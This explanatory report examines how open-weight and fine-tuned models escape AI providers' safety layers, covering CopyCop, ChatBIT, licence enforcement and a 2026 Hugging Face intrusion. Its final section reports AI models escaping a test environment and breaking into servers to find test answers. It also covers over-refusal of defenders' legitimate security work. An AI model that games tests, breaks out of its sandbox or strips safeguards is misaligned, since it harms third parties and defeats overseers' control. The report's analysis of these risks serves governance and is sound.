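# Fine-tuned open-weight models outside AI providers' safety policies, and how they can be governed

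## What a provider's safety policy controls, and what changes when a model is downloaded

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a file of numbers called weights. There are billions of them, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and training adjusts them until together they represent what the model knows. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), keep the file on servers they control and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Developers of open-weight models publish the file. Meta, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all done so, and OpenAI has too, alongside its closed models. "Open-weight" is a narrower term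 than "open source", which means that the developer has also published the source code.

People who download a model often change it before using it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch because the model has already learned grammar and general knowledge. It changes the weights, which determine the model's behaviour, so it can alter the model's tone, its knowledge of a subject or which requests it refuses.

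Self-hosting a model means running it on machines that one owns or rents, without passing any request through the original developer. The practice is common. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 self-hosted services open to the public internet, many of them poorly secured. That figure would not include models running on a laptop or on a server inside a company's own network. People who lack the hardware can use an inference host, a company that runs other developers' models on its servers and sells access. Model files are mostly distributed through model-sharing sites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. Users can download a model that a developer has published there, alter it and upload the new version for others to download.

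AI companies have built most of their safety rules around the services they run, but a downloaded model runs outside those services. This weakens some layers of protection more than others.

### The layers of a closed provider's system

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a layered system that combines a written policy, training, automatic checks on live conversations, longer-term monitoring and action against accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same combination at Google and OpenAI.

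The first layer of control is the usage policy, a list of prohibited uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company or an authorised reseller, and end users of other firms' products that include Claude. The policy binds users by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), an agreement between the user and the company, incorporate it. This layer therefore works only if the provider has a customer who has accepted the terms and wants something the provider can withhold.

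Anthropic's policy governs how customers use its products, not their conduct in general. It doesn't cover a developer who downloads another company's model and never opens a Claude account, or the work a paying Claude customer does on a self-hosted model. However, the policy forbids customers to train another model on Claude's outputs without permission (a practice known as distillation), so anyone who gathered training data that way to modify a model did break Anthropic's terms. Criminal law applies to everyone, and the developer of an open-weight model can attach a licence to it, but Meta's Llama models have been used in a propaganda network and in military research, so it is unclear how much such terms achieve.

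Trained refusals are the layer that most users notice. Before release, developers train a model to decline certain requests. At Anthropic, safeguards staff work with the fine-tuning teams on what Claude should and should not do, and the model learns, for example, to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or plan a fraud. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so it is the only layer that remains when someone downloads the model. An unaltered open-weight model will still decline many requests on a private laptop with no internet connection. However, anyone who holds the weights can remove trained refusals quickly and cheaply, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight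 model "those safeguards are gone", which is about right for users who want to remove them but too strong for those who run the model unaltered. To keep this layer in place, a provider would have to control the weights after release. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive fine-tuning, including those in the Deep Ignorance models.

Refusals also fail in closed models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report of May 2026, notes that clever phrasing can get a chatbot to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, while other users complain that it refuses harmless questions. Partly because refusals are unreliable, providers also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's filters are themselves versions of Claude, each prompted or fine-tuned to spot one type of violation, and several can run at once during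 a conversation. When one detects, say, a likely attempt to write spam, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it.

A provider can enforce a filter only if it controls the path between the user and the model, and when a model is self-hosted, the user controls that path. Some developers publish filters with their open weights. Casper and colleagues call these filters valuable but trivial to disable. The UK AI Security Institute still considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as components other developers can build into their products. A company that offers a chatbot to its customers has its own reasons to leave the filter on, but the filter then serves whoever operates the model and no longer restricts them.

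Account monitoring looks for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which helps it spot activity such as automated influence operations. To do this, a provider needs a record of traffic and some way to tie it to an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a suspected Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* covers five cases from the same document in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology with possible weapons applications and Anthropic banned the accounts.

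If those people had used self-hosted models, no AI company could have noticed, and the document would not exist. Losing such reporting gets less attention than losing refusals, but it may matter as much to governments and researchers, who use the disclosures to learn how misuse is developing. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, most of them after automatic matching against known images. A model on a private machine generates no such reports. Monitoring also makes exceptions possible. Anthropic lets security and life-science researchers apply for looser safeguards, which it could hardly offer to users it cannot identify.

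Providers use monitoring to decide which accounts to ban. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026). The total covers breaches of any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it is not a count of dangerous users. A ban also closes an account without necessarily stopping the person behind it. Anthropic's policy forbids opening a new account to get round a ban, presumably because people try. In one intrusion described in its threat report, the attackers used a victim's stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's threat report of February 2026, adds that an attacker may use different AI models at different points in an operation. A ban therefore hinders an attacker less when other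 models are available, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account that the provider could close.

The last layer is the power to change or withdraw the model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI deleted the page, every existing copy would still work. A developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, which is a problem for well-meaning users too.

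Withdrawing a model still has some effect. The UK AI Security Institute points out that halting downloads slows the model's spread, and a developer can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But removing the original page does little once other people have copied the model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose makers have removed the trained refusals, found that others had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, mostly into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. One account responsible for 936 of these copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies further down the chain are still in circulation.

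### One prohibited request in four settings

Suppose someone wants fifty emails that imitate a bank's and link to a fake login page. This is phishing, which Anthropic's policy prohibits by name. The person could try to generate the emails through a provider's API, a model they fine-tuned on the provider's own service, an inference host, or a fine-tuned model running at home.

| Layer | Provider's API | Fine-tuning offered by the provider | Inference host running an open-weight model | Self-hosted fine-tuned model |
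|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Provider's | Provider's | Host's own | None, apart from any licence |
| Trained refusals | In place | In place, possibly weaker | Depends on the version on offer | Whatever the modifier left |
| Filters | Provider's | Provider's | If the host wants them | If the user wants them |
| Account monitoring | Provider | Provider | If the host keeps and reads records | None |
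| Bans | Provider | Provider | Host | None |
| Update or withdrawal | Provider, for all users | Provider, for all users | Host can drop the model | Only the user |

Every layer applies when the request goes through the API. The model will probably decline. If the person describes the emails as training material for bank staff and the model complies, a filter may still catch the text. If the filter misses it, monitoring is designed to detect patterns such as fifty near-identical messages to fifty recipients. None of these checks is certain to work, but the request has to get past several of them, and they fail for different reasons.

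Fine-tuning through a provider's service looks similar to self-hosting from the customer's side, but the provider keeps the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private variant on them and runs it on its own servers. The provider's terms, filters and monitoring still apply, and it can ban the customer or switch the variant off. However, the customer's data can weaken the model's trained refusals, because training on it changes the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have used such services to get round a model's safety training, and that even fine-tuning with no bad intent can bring out harmful behaviour. Providers can respond by checking the training data and testing the finished variant. In the phishing case, a weakened refusal might let the request through, but the emails would still have to pass the output filter, and the provider could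 investigate the account.

When a model runs on an inference host, its developer does not see the request and cannot close the account. The host could, if it chose, run nearly every layer in the table in the developer's place. Some hosts instead make a lack of safeguards a selling point. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto start-up that offers an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards. According to SC Media, customers can add their own moderation layer, and the company says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The phishing request might well succeed there, but the host could still keep a record of it, and a court or the police would have a company to approach.

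A single website can offer models from both settings. 10a Labs describes a commercial service with 144 models, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open-weight ones that refuse almost nothing. If a request fails on one model, the customer can pick another.

In the self-hosted case, the person downloads a version from which somebody else has already removed the refusals, so they need no skill in fine-tuning, and asks it for the emails. No provider's terms apply, nothing filters the answer, and the only record is on the person's own disk. The remaining controls are outside the model. The emails have to pass a mail company's spam filter, the false login page needs a web address and a server, and the bank watches for strange logins. OpenAI's misuse investigations give some support to relying on these controls. It reports that attackers typically combine AI with older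 tools such as websites and social media accounts, which gives other companies something to detect. There is much less to detect when a person can complete the harm alone, with text or images that never leave the machine.

### How many modified models there are

The number of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News. CBS News found that by October 2026, a search on the site for the most common label for these models returned more than 8,000. Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model now has a version with its refusals removed. He may be exaggerating about obscure models, but altered copies of well-known ones are easy to find.

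These three figures count only models labelled with the name of one method for removing refusals, so they miss models altered in other ways and include any that are mislabelled. Researchers who used other search criteria got different numbers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models collected from Hugging Face up to March 2025. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories, the project pages on which the site keeps its models. 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These last three counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first and last are nearly equal although a year separates them, which reflects differences in method.

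The count by 10a Labs best shows what the totals consist of. Only 3,471 of the 12,360 repositories hold original altered models. Another 8,164 are repackaged copies, 547 are blends of several models, and 178 are sets of training data. A headline total can therefore overstate the number of distinct models by a factor of three or more. The finer breakdown may also be unreliable, because 10a Labs used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check the results against human judgement. In its data, producers published about 89 original altered models a month up to late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once the work had become easier to automate.

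Download figures are only a rough guide to how much these models are used. The models that Lin and colleagues found had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so the top ten must account for at least a seventh of the total, and a typical model had far fewer downloads than the average. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, gives a figure of 13 million downloads for models made with one removal program, but that figure comes from the program's developer. Any of these counts may include repeat downloads by one person, downloads by automated systems, and downloads by researchers who study the problem. An inference host may also download a file once and serve the model to thousands of customers. Download counts can therefore overstate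 or understate use, and nobody has a way to correct for the error.

A download also does not indicate its purpose. Security testers and police forces have uses for models that do not refuse requests, and some people resent being refused. NPR's evidence of harmful use consisted of anecdotes, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have consulted an uncensored model about explosives. The closest thing to a measurement is a study of software built on these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious in design, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud or malware, or for content that depends on the missing safeguards. The other 1,232 could serve lawful or harmful ends. The classification is based on how developers describe and design their software, so it does not measure how many people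 run these programs or whether anyone has been harmed by them.

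## Llama in a propaganda network and in military research, and what licence terms can do

Meta releases its open-weight Llama models under a licence that includes a usage policy. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits disinformation and military applications, among many other things. A Russian propaganda network nevertheless appears to have used Llama to fill its fake news sites, and researchers at a Chinese military academy fine-tuned it for intelligence work. Neither group needed an account with Meta, so the company had no account to suspend and could only point to its licence.

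### CopyCop

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a covert Russian influence network whose websites pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checking organisations. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network set up at least 300 such sites between January and September 2025, most aimed at readers in France, Germany and the United States. The company considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

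The evidence that CopyCop runs its own model is circumstantial but fairly strong. Some published articles still contained the model's remarks to its operator. One, from February 2025, mentioned a knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training data ends) of January 2023. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. He later told French television that he did not rely on commercial APIs, and the footage showed a script for running a model locally. At a web address linked to him, investigators also found a login page of the kind people use to chat with self-hosted models.

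Recorded Future concluded from this evidence that CopyCop was "very likely" using self-hosted, uncensored models. Its identification of the exact model is less well supported. The analysts looked for a Llama version with a similar cutoff date, although the cutoff a model gives for itself is often wrong, and then named the two most popular uncensored variants as candidates. They also call the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another. Both candidates are publicly downloadable models that other people had modified. Dougan's request to TASS shows that he wanted to fine-tune a model on Russian news, but not that he did so.

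Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this is why the operators, after leaving the commercial services, struggled to get cleanly formatted text and let so many stray remarks through. Those remarks helped to expose the network. The safeguards on closed models may therefore have done some good, by leaving the operators with a model that followed instructions less reliably.

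The harm that Llama added is harder to judge. CopyCop's most successful stories are invented scandals, often with a deepfake video or a fake whistleblower, which pro-Russian influencers spread on social media. The language model mostly rewrote ordinary news so that the sites looked like working newspapers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or attracted any mention on social media. Llama let the network publish many articles cheaply and made its sites look somewhat more legitimate, but the network would probably have survived without it. Meta does not appear to have commented publicly on the findings.

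### ChatBIT

The Chinese case is better documented, because the developers published a paper about it. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model called ChatBIT. Some of the six researchers worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two civilian universities. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected from the internet. They intended the model for open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public material.

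Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, also a Llama derivative. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Neither measures whether the answer is true, so the scores do not really support the researchers' conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable.

The paper appeared in June 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang (2024), brought it wide attention about five months later. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers had not specified whether anyone had put it into service. Its use in strategic planning and command decisions was planned for the future. The report also stated that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but this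 comparison seems to go back to a claim about Vicuna.

Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same paper and several others, that such adaptations are improving China's defence capabilities. In one of his examples, researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to help plan radar jamming in a simulation and raised the system's score by 25 to 31 per cent. These papers establish that Chinese military researchers were experimenting with Llama, but they are weak evidence of any operational capability, particularly as the researchers had reason to present their results well.

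Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized" and contrary to the usage policy. A spokesperson added that a single, outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The spokesperson's claim was self-serving, but later evidence partly supports it. Haver (2025) found in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools on a mixture of foreign and Chinese models, and that the PLA was very likely quick to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Without Llama, Chinese military researchers would have lost some time in 2023 and 2024, but they would not have lacked a model for long.

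### How a usage policy becomes binding

A licence is a permission with conditions. Ordinary software licences rely on copyright law, which prohibits copying a program without permission. Someone who breaks the conditions risks losing that permission and infringing copyright. Meta makes compliance with its usage policy one of the conditions. Under its Llama 3 policy, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, and a breach of the equivalent policy for Llama 4 can end the licence.

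It is doubtful whether developers can use copyright to enforce licence terms on model weights. Copyright protects what human authors create, but an automatic training process produces the numbers in a weights file. No court has settled the point, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, consider weights less likely than source code to qualify. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and a contract binds only people who have agreed to it. American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms behind a link that the user had no reason to notice.

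This matters for CopyCop, whose operators probably downloaded a version that a third party had modified and uploaded. Whether they agreed to Meta's terms would depend on what that third party had put on the download page. For ChatBIT, it isn't certain which Llama the researchers used. Their abstract names LLaMA-13B, which suggests the first generation, released in early 2023 for research and non-commercial use, but Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2. Meta would have had to establish which version they used before it could tell a court which terms they had broken.

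### Enforcing the policy against CopyCop and ChatBIT

Even if Meta's terms did bind both groups, the company could enforce them only after learning of the breach. It publishes an email address for reports of violations, but it cannot look for violations itself because it receives no traffic from self-hosted models. Outsiders uncovered both cases, largely because the users were careless or open. ChatBIT's developers named their base model in a journal, CopyCop left the model's remarks in its articles, and Dougan talked about his methods on camera. A more discreet user would probably have escaped notice, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often people break these terms.

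The six people who used Llama for ChatBIT were easy to identify because they signed their paper. Recorded Future could name a likely operator of CopyCop and his likely backers, after several organisations had spent years studying the network's web addresses. That evidence is enough for a public report, but a lawsuit would require proof that a particular person or body had used Llama, and the analysts could not say for certain which version was running.

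A claim would then need a court that could enforce its orders against the defendant. With some exceptions, foreign states are immune from suit in American courts, and the Academy of Military Science is part of the Chinese armed forces. A Chinese court is very unlikely to punish it for breaking an American company's rules. Dougan is an American citizen, so a US court could more plausibly claim authority over him, but he lives in Moscow. Recorded Future, citing the US Treasury and the Washington Post, reports that Russian military intelligence paid for his servers. A Russian court seems unlikely to order him to switch them off.

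Even a court victory would have achieved little. The natural remedy is to terminate the licence and order the user to stop, but the model file would still work, and outsiders could not check whether the user had obeyed. Damages would also be hard to establish, because Meta gives the model away and lost no fee. The people CopyCop deceived or impersonated have suffered more than Meta, but they are not parties to the licence.

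Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* makes the same criticism more harshly. The criticism is fair for users like the propaganda network and the PLA researchers, because the policy did not restrain them. It did give Meta a basis for publicly disowning the PLA's work, which probably helped the company.

### Licences with and without use restrictions

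Many open-weight models have no usage policy to enforce. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Only 106 (21 per cent) had a usage policy mentioned in their documentation. About 61 per cent had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63). These licences come from ordinary software and let anyone use, change and share the work for almost any purpose. Another 75 models had no stated licence.

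| Model family | Licence | Restrictions on use | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own | Usage policy inside the licence | Licence ends |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own terms | Separate policy that the terms include | Google may restrict use |
| DeepSeek, models under its own licence | DeepSeek's own | Attached to the licence, including a ban on military use | DeepSeek may restrict use |
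| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Policy on a website, which neither the licence nor the model cards mention | Warnings, removal and similar steps |
| Other models under plain Apache 2.0 or MIT | Apache 2.0 or MIT | None | None |

A developer cannot simply add a usage policy to a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants everyone broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing the work on, which do not include a ban on particular uses. The Open Source Definition, the standard by which the Open Source Initiative approves licences, also rules out discrimination against any field of activity, including warfare. Qwen's licence grants nearly unlimited use, but Alibaba restricts some of that use on its website. In a dispute the licence would probably prevail, since it is the document that users receive.

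Developers still have good reasons to choose permissive licences. Companies know these licences and don't need a lawyer to interpret them. European law also exempts some models under free and open-source licences from certain documentation duties, so a developer that restricts use may take on extra paperwork. Meta's policy achieved little against CopyCop and the PLA, so a developer could reasonably doubt that a stricter licence would do much to prevent misuse.

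### Where terms get lost, and where they still have influence

Licence terms can also get lost as people modify and share a model. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, carry an MIT licence, but each is also subject to the licence of its base model. A user who sees only "MIT" will miss the second set of terms. Anyone who later modifies the model may copy the documentation carelessly or leave it out.

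Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Programmers who use a product like this receive the model's answers, but not the weights, the model card or the licence. They will know about the original developer's terms only if the company selling the product passes them on. That company may not have seen those terms itself if it gets the model through an inference host, because it may read the host's contract and never open the original licence.

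But unlike CopyCop, Cursor has an office, revenue that a court could reach, corporate customers whose lawyers want to know what they are buying, and competitors with reason to point out a breach. A company in that position will usually prefer to comply or negotiate than to test in court whether anyone can own model weights. The licence terms can therefore influence its conduct even if their legal footing is uncertain. Meta seems to assume this in one clause of its licence, which requires services with more than 700 million users to ask for separate permission. Only a handful of companies are that large, and all of them are easy to find.

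American defence contractors may be another example. On 4 November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would open Llama to US national security agencies and the firms that work for them. Gizmodo noted the contrast with Meta's ban on military use. The Intercept (2024) reported that after the change, Scale AI, a contractor then valued at $14 billion, used Llama 3 in a chat tool for government users. This does not prove that Scale had been waiting for permission, but a company with government contracts would have taken a strange risk by breaking a published licence. The PLA's researchers ran no such risk. The ban therefore had the most effect on organisations that Meta turned out to be willing to serve.

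### A proposal to join up model cards, policies and licences

Chae and colleagues proposed to fix the system by coordinating three documents. The model card, which accompanies a model on a sharing site, would describe what people are downloading. The usage policy would list prohibited uses, and the licence would make the policy binding.

On the card, developers would list the base model and any other model whose outputs had shaped the new one, describe how they trained it to refuse requests, and report how it behaved when testers made harmful requests directly, through role-play or by gradual escalation. Anyone who modified the model would have to update the card and repeat the tests. The proposal also includes a redrafted Apache 2.0 licence that covers weights, derivatives and outputs. It requires modifiers to include the licence with any copy they distribute, and it lets the licensor terminate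 the licence for a material breach of an attached usage policy, which is taken from Meta's Llama 4.

Existing model cards are poor enough to justify the effort, and probably worse than the survey suggests. The researchers counted a card as dealing with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons if it contained any term from a list, which included any word beginning with "capabilit". A card that only advertised a model's coding capabilities would have counted, yet only 256 of the 500 models passed.

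Chae and colleagues discuss two obvious weaknesses in the proposal. Developers would be describing their own products and could leave out whatever looks bad. The researchers reply that inconsistencies between three linked documents would be easier to spot, and that outside audits could help. They also concede that breaches are hard to detect and lawsuits often impractical. They would therefore add acknowledgement screens before downloads, channels for reporting misuse, and better visibility for well-documented models. Hosting sites would also remove, delist or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. The researchers have no evidence yet that any of these measures reduces misuse, and they leave measuring the effect to future research.

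ChatBIT would almost certainly have gone ahead under these rules. Its developers named their base model voluntarily, so a better model card would have revealed little. Meta already banned military use but could not enforce the ban, and the new licence would have largely repeated it. An acknowledgement screen might have troubled the civilian co-authors, but probably not an institute whose purpose is military research.

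CopyCop is the case the proposal might have affected, mainly through the hosting site. If the site had removed uncensored Llama variants after repeated reports of misuse, the next propaganda network would have had to search a little harder for one. The effect on CopyCop itself would have been slight, because its operators would already have had their copy by then. The site would also have had to remove popular models based on an educated guess, since Recorded Future could offer only two likely candidates for the model CopyCop used.

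## Hugging Face's use of an open model after the July 2026 intrusion, and lawful reasons to leave a provider's policy

CopyCop's operators and the developers of ChatBIT used Llama in ways that Meta prohibited. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face turned to a self-hosted model to investigate what an intruder had done after breaking into its servers, a purpose few people would object to.

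### The intrusion and the blocked requests

The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a long series of actions by itself. It got in through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in how the site processes uploaded data, then collected access credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Staff then wanted a model to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the sequence of the attack, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

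Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. In a later summary covering about 17,600 actions, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company credits open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, with deciphering most of the code that the agent had encrypted.

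Hugging Face does not mention any fine-tuning, so this is a case of self-hosting alone. GLM-5.2 may have answered because Z.ai trained it to refuse less, or because the staff used it without a filter.

Some of the coverage gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Mint's headline, *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, suggests that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the model helped the company contain the attack quickly, but the company's written disclosure credits the model only with the analysis afterwards.

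Accounts also differ on whose safeguards got in the way. The disclosure of 16 July refers to "providers" in the plural and names none. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune four days later, mentions a single unnamed American model. Jernite told CNBC that one of the models was Anthropic's Fable 5. Hugging Face published a second report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), it names Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The models therefore did some of the work, and the evidence points to one provider, although the first disclosure used the plural.

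When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it. It guessed, wrongly, that it was either a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight model without safeguards. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The case shows a defender benefiting from an open-weight model, but it is not evidence for or against attackers using such models.

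### Why a filter blocks defenders

A security analyst who finds a scrambled command in a server log might paste it into a chatbot and ask what it does and which systems it would work on. A criminal who has bought the same command and can't get it to run might ask the identical question, and the answer would help both of them. The provider's filter receives only the text, which doesn't show why the person is asking. An explanation from the analyst that she is responding to an attack wouldn't distinguish her from the criminal, because he could write the same thing.

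A provider therefore has to choose how strict its filter should be, and most of the requests it blocks may be legitimate even if the filter is fairly accurate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 security requests, 10 come from attackers and 990 from defenders, and the filter blocks 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 10 per cent of the defenders'. It blocks 9 requests from attackers and 99 from defenders, so eleven of every twelve blocked requests are legitimate. A provider might still accept that ratio, because a blocked defender usually loses some time while a successful attacker can do serious damage. During an intrusion, however, losing time is also serious.

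Anthropic also had reason to be cautious because the US government had restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, after reports that users could bypass its safeguards on hacking. Hugging Face submitted real attack code to the same model a month later.

The available figures on wrongly blocked requests seem to conflict. When Fable 5's filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that over 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests with much worse results. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators counted refusals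 on about 35 per cent of tasks, including some ordinary science questions that the filter had misclassified.

All of these figures can be true, because most people who use Fable 5 never ask about hacking or viruses. An average over all sessions therefore reveals little about what a security team experiences. The tests are also limited, because benchmark questions aren't a sample of defenders' real work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, which suggests that Hugging Face's experience was not an isolated case. No provider seems to have published refusal rates for verified security staff.

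### Trusted access for vetted defenders

If the text of a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a provider can check who is sending it. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 10 August, it announced two levels of access for approved defenders in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The lower level, Daybreak Blue, covers malware analysis and incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Hugging Face was trying to do this work. The higher level, Daybreak Red, adds more advanced defence and some offensive tasks. Through a similar scheme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic began offering its Mythos models in April to organisations that manage critical infrastructure.

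These programmes keep controls that self-hosting removes. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations among OpenAI's conditions. If an approved customer turned out to be an attacker, OpenAI would have their name and a record of their use, and could close their account.

The main weakness of OpenAI's programme for a company under attack is timing, because OpenAI reviews each application before granting access and warns that approval is not automatic. Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, joined only after the intrusion. Using an open model also takes preparation. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own servers before an attack.

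Eligibility may be a problem too. OpenAI considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and a security firm can show this more easily than a regional hospital with two IT staff. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting approved security companies build the models into products and services for their clients, so the hospital could get help through a supplier, if it has one.

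Approved access also requires users to send their data to an outside company that can disable the model. The logs Hugging Face analysed contained live credentials, which it would have had to send to such a company. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate them from its other users, so it disabled both models worldwide, as AI Central's *Grounded* recounts. Vetted users of Mythos 5, the more restricted model, lost access too.

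### Other reasons to self-host

Confidentiality matters outside emergencies as well. A hospital might want a model fine-tuned on patient records but be unwilling or legally unable to send them to a provider. A closed provider can promise by contract not to keep the data or train on it. Self-hosting removes the need to rely on that promise, but the data is then only as safe as the organisation's own machines. Hugging Face did its analysis on infrastructure that an intruder had recently accessed, although it had rebuilt the affected parts first.

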